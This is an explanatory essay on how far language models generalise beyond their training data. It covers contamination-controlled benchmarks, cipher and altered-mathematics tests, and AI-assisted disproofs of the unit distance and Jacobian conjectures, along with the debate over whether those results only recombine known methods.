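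Eight bits is a weak baseline, since counting common letters would beat it. The researchers used stronger baselines on six other kinds of data. A bigram model counts which byte follows which, gzip shortens repeated strings, and PPMd predicts each byte from what followed the same few bytes earlier. Like the transformer, these methods learn about the data only as they process it. The table shows the results in bits per byte.

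| Data | Transformer | PPMd | gzip | Bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.47 | 2.36 |
| Source code | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.40 | 3.76 |
| DNA | 1.94 | 2.09 | 2.25 | 1.99 |
| Music | 2.63 | 2.99 | 3.93 | 3.59 |
| Proteins | 3.89 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 4.21 |
| Speech | 4.18 | 4.90 | 6.35 | 5.32 |

The transformer did best on all six, by 15% on source code but less than 3% on DNA, so it had learned something more useful than counting repeated strings. There is no such comparison for Wikipedia, and the researchers acknowledge that the model still predicts it less well than modern language models do. A low prediction error there could come largely from spelling, common words and stock phrases. The experiment did not test whether the model could follow an instruction or answer a question about the text.

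Real language also had some influence on the design, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of the random programs according to how well the trained model predicted natural language. Choosing settings this way uses far less information about language than a training set contains.

The same model could learn some rules about numbers. Given a list counting up from 2, it learned to continue correctly, although it took longer to learn the numbers that required carrying a digit. After 8,192 examples of comparing three-digit numbers, it picked the larger one 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they were within about a fifteenth of each other.

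It also predicted which whole numbers are prime, with a loss of 0.28 bits per number after a million numbers, compared with 0.37 for a method that uses only how common primes are at that size. It did no better than chance on the binary digits of π. A short program can generate those digits, but the earlier digits give no usable clue to the rule.

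## Problems whose answers are not in the training data

Training a model only on historical or artificial text can keep the answers to a test out of its training data, but models trained this way are far weaker than commercial ones. To test stronger models, researchers alter familiar problems so that remembered answers no longer fit, or they set problems that nobody has solved. Models have failed in surprising ways on altered problems, but they have also produced impressive results in mathematics on unsolved ones.

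### Common and rare versions of a task

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, and when a task is rare in the training data, even if the steps are no harder.

One test used shift ciphers, like the one in talkie's Python problem. Moving each letter 13 places turns "the" into "gur", and moving it 12 places gives "ftq". The two ciphers are equally easy to undo, but the 13-place one is much more common online. The probability of the answer mattered too. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

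Although a cipher has only one correct solution, a model that decodes unreliably and fills the gaps from its prior will be more accurate when the solution is a probable sentence. Suppose the model is choosing between the correct word and one alternative. The table uses invented numbers to show the probability of the correct word for two strengths of evidence from the cipher.

| Evidence for the correct word | Prior odds 5 to 1 in its favour | Prior odds 20 to 1 against it |
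|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.98% | 98% |

Better decoding reduces the effect of the prior but doesn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

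On rare versions of tasks, o1 did far better than earlier models. It scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% for the first letter. But it again did better on common versions when the researchers made some of the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was the same, o1 sometimes wrote far more reasoning for the rare version.

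### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems from 2021. Later models may have trained on its questions and answers, so contamination could partly explain a high score. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models and reported consistently lower accuracy on the new versions. Adding one clause that only seemed relevant reduced accuracy by up to 65%. They concluded that the models were not really reasoning.

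In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez repeated the main test on 20 of the models. A model that struggles with one template may fail all 50 versions of it, so the 5,000 new questions are not independent tests. When they accounted for this, only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and accounting for that made the change non-significant in half of those eight.

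With only 100 templates, a small but real drop could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the other 12 models may still have been affected. But the original results were too weak to support a general conclusion about reasoning. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses.

Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant text to the same 100 problems in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 98% of the original problems. It scored 97% both after rewording and with irrelevant sentences. Those two scores are averages that give more weight to larger changes. GPT-4o mini, an older model, fell from 89% to 68% when Golsefid added irrelevant sentences.

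Golsefid kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still give it. Golsefid's test can show that irrelevant text no longer distracts a model much, but it is worse than *GSM-Symbolic* at detecting contamination.

Golsefid also made some problems unanswerable. The four models usually flagged missing essential information, scoring 92% to 95%. When the problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 7% to 8%, because they usually did the arithmetic anyway. School problems almost always have an answer, so this may be another effect of familiarity. Golsefid also asked the models for a number, which probably made the error more likely.

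A stricter test changes the rules so that the familiar answer is wrong. In ordinary arithmetic 14 + 57 is 71, but in base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, it is 73. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in several bases other than 10. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the arithmetic signs in GSM8K problems new meanings. A plus sign might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2", so remembering the published answer would not help.

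In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained with reinforcement learning were less accurate when a question's premises contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 64% to 36% for the model with 3 billion weights and from 75% to 41% for the one with 7 billion. In their written reasoning, the models used remembered facts instead of the new premises. Like tests that put false passages in a prompt, this test measures both whether a model accepts a premise and whether it can reason from it.

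Familiarity therefore still affected models released in 2024 and 2025, although the reasoning models were much less sensitive to it on several tests. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, but mathematicians have written new research problems to test them. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project whose contributors have solved their problems but never put the solutions online. Experts judged four AI systems' solutions to the ten problems in its second batch. The systems used models available in May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one solution was correct and needed at most minor revisions.

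### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. In a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 4 others at distance 1, 8 at distance √5 and 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into one unit. With larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of unit pairs grows at least as fast as

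n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model proved that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, for some fixed ε > 0. Nine mathematicians verified the result and published a shorter proof, with their comments, as *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

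The points of Erdős's grid correspond to complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The new proof replaces these with a sequence of richer number systems whose degree, a measure of their complexity, keeps growing. In the shorter proof, a system indexed by f gives a set of n points, where

n ≤ A^f and 2 × (number of unit distances) ≥ B^f

and A and B stay the same for every f. It follows that

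2 × (number of unit distances) ≥ n^(log B / log A)

If B is larger than A, the exponent is above 1 and stays there as f grows. This requires number systems with very many elements of size exactly 1. With the values in the shorter proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.

Most of the ideas were already known. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to construct suitable infinite sequences of number systems, and mathematicians had used these sequences in coding theory and sphere packing. The method for finding many elements of size 1 resembles earlier work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. The main new step was to apply these ideas to unit distances while letting the degree grow.

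Will Sawin, one of the nine, explained why people could have missed this. The most natural generalisation uses more and more points from one fixed number system. Every such system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. Tsimerman had also thought of increasing the degree, but it seemed daunting and such attempts often fail.

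Melanie Matchett Wood thought that experts like those in the group would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. But without the model's proof, they would have had no particular reason to look. Thomas Bloom noted that Erdős had always believed the conjecture, so most people had probably tried to prove it. The model spent most of its reasoning trying to disprove it.

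### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map sends each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The map can be reversed near any point where the determinant is not zero. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Keller posed in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

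On July 19, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, F₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone can check the calculation, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions, and the same map with extra coordinates left unchanged disproves it in every higher dimension.

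The map is easy to check, but a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it, as Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant for a typical map of this degree would have more than a thousand non-constant terms, but for this map they all cancel.

Tao also gave a more natural way to understand the map. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been L, so three different pairs give the same product. If L and Q have no root in common, their roots remain distinct after a small change to the cubic, so the multiplication can still be reversed locally. Rescaling each pair suitably and keeping only certain cubics leaves a three-dimensional set of pairs. Surprisingly, polynomials can convert this set into ordinary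 three-dimensional space and back. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

Other mathematicians also found familiar ideas behind the counterexample. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes it in terms of the tangent lines of a curve and calls the mechanism "strikingly classical". *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) derives essentially the same map using elementary algebra and the simplest choice at each step.

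Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 but found this derivation only after seeing the counterexample. It starts from a third coordinate that factorises, a feature of Alpöge's map that a former student had pointed out. The derivation shows that the counterexample needed no advanced theory, but it doesn't show that the right starting point was easy to find.

Less is known about how the AI worked on the counterexample than on the unit distance proof. Van den Essen wrote that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the counterexample, beyond using Fable. The model is unlikely to have copied it, since a published counterexample to such a well-known conjecture would have attracted attention. Two days after the announcement, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude about the conjecture, and it replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This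 is weaker evidence against copying, because a model can fail to recall something in its training data.

### Learning from its own attempts

Neither answer was in any known document, but modern models also learn from their own successful attempts during reinforcement learning, and these can include solutions that no person wrote. A solution with a probability of 0.1% should appear about once in a thousand attempts. If the reward multiplies its weight by 1,000 in the formula for the penalised optimum, its probability rises to 50%.

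This can also help with problems the model has never attempted. Suppose a proof needs five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the proof once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on other problems raises its success on each step to 80%, it completes the proof 33% of the time.

A model can be trained on an unsolved problem. For example, a program can check a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without needing a known answer, so training could reward a model for finding a correct one. Outsiders usually can't tell which problems a company has used for training, so even if they search the pretraining text and don't find an answer, the model may have practised on the problem.

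When a model reasons at length, it adds its partial results to the context, not the weights, and can then build on them, as Chaudhry and colleagues' reasoning model did with facts it recalled. Without tools or outside sources, the model can only work out consequences of what is already in the weights and the prompt. Finding those consequences can still be difficult, as it is when proving a theorem from known assumptions.

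*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes how much a model may write while working on an unsolved problem. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. That is about 31 times what a one-million-token context window can hold.

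*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) tested a system that saves partial results, objections and failed attempts and passes them to later rounds. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system arrived at the main structure of the unit distance disproof in 15 rounds. The researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew the conjecture was false. Still, the result suggests that another company's model could find the same approach from what it had learned in training.

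A new fact in the prompt can also redirect a model's search. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found a counterexample to a related conjecture after its user told it that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample might exist. When Claude Fable 5 was given this four-variable counterexample, it found one with three variables.

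### Recombining known methods

A sceptic can accept that both results are correct and new but argue that they only recombine known methods. The unit distance disproof uses existing number theory, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture relies on classical geometry. Ruis and colleagues found that even simple mathematical answers depended on documents demonstrating a procedure, and Tao points out that models learn from theories that mathematicians have spent centuries refining. Models also have advantages that don't require new concepts, such as broad knowledge and the ability to keep pursuing unpromising ideas. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

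The sceptic can add that both results are counterexamples. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first thought the model had proved the unit distance conjecture, which would probably have required a major new idea. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. Companies also tend to announce successes and not failures, as Tao notes, so the published results don't show how often models fail.

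The reply is that human mathematicians combine known methods too. Arul Shankar called the unit distance argument a very "human" but extremely ingenious proof, and thought it showed that models can have original ideas. Daniel Litt compared it to Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, two earlier breakthroughs that used short, clever arguments. Tsimerman warned that the steps of a finished proof always look more obvious than they were.

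The reply is convincing about generalisation. A model that solves a new problem by combining known methods has done well on a case outside its training data, even if every method came from that data. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because there are so many results. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. But neither point shows whether models can develop the kind of new theory that some problems seem to require.

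### Evidence that could settle the question

Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. Ten bits give 1,024 possibilities, and 40 bits give about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of increasing degree. Gowers thinks the full list would be fairly short. Guth and Katz's proof on a related problem, about the number of different distances between points, would probably need a longer one because it brought in several unexpected ideas.

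The sceptic's case would be stronger if models kept solving problems with short lists of hints but failed on those with long ones. Gowers doesn't expect this pattern to last, and predicts that AI will solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than they looked. The measure is still informal, and the length of a list is hard to estimate fairly once the proof is known.

Researchers could also test this by removing an ingredient of the proof from the training data. They could train one model with work on Golod and Shafarevich's number systems and another without it, then give both the unit distance problem. If only the model trained on that work succeeded, its proof would depend on the model having read about the ingredient. If the other model reinvented the ingredient, recombination would be a much less plausible explanation. Talkie's attempts at Python are a small version of this test,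 but a model capable of research would be far more expensive to train, and the filter would have to catch every textbook and paper that mentions the idea.

Peter Sarnak has proposed a more extreme version, the "AlphaZero Test", which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. It would ask a theorem prover to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with no outside data or theory. In its original form, the conjecture concerns the whole numbers τ(n) that appear as coefficients when one multiplies out

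x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

and claims that |τ(p)| ≤ 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using deep theory that earlier mathematicians had developed. A system that proved it without access to that theory would have to find another route or invent much of the theory itself. Failure would tell us less, since no human mathematician has had to start from so little.
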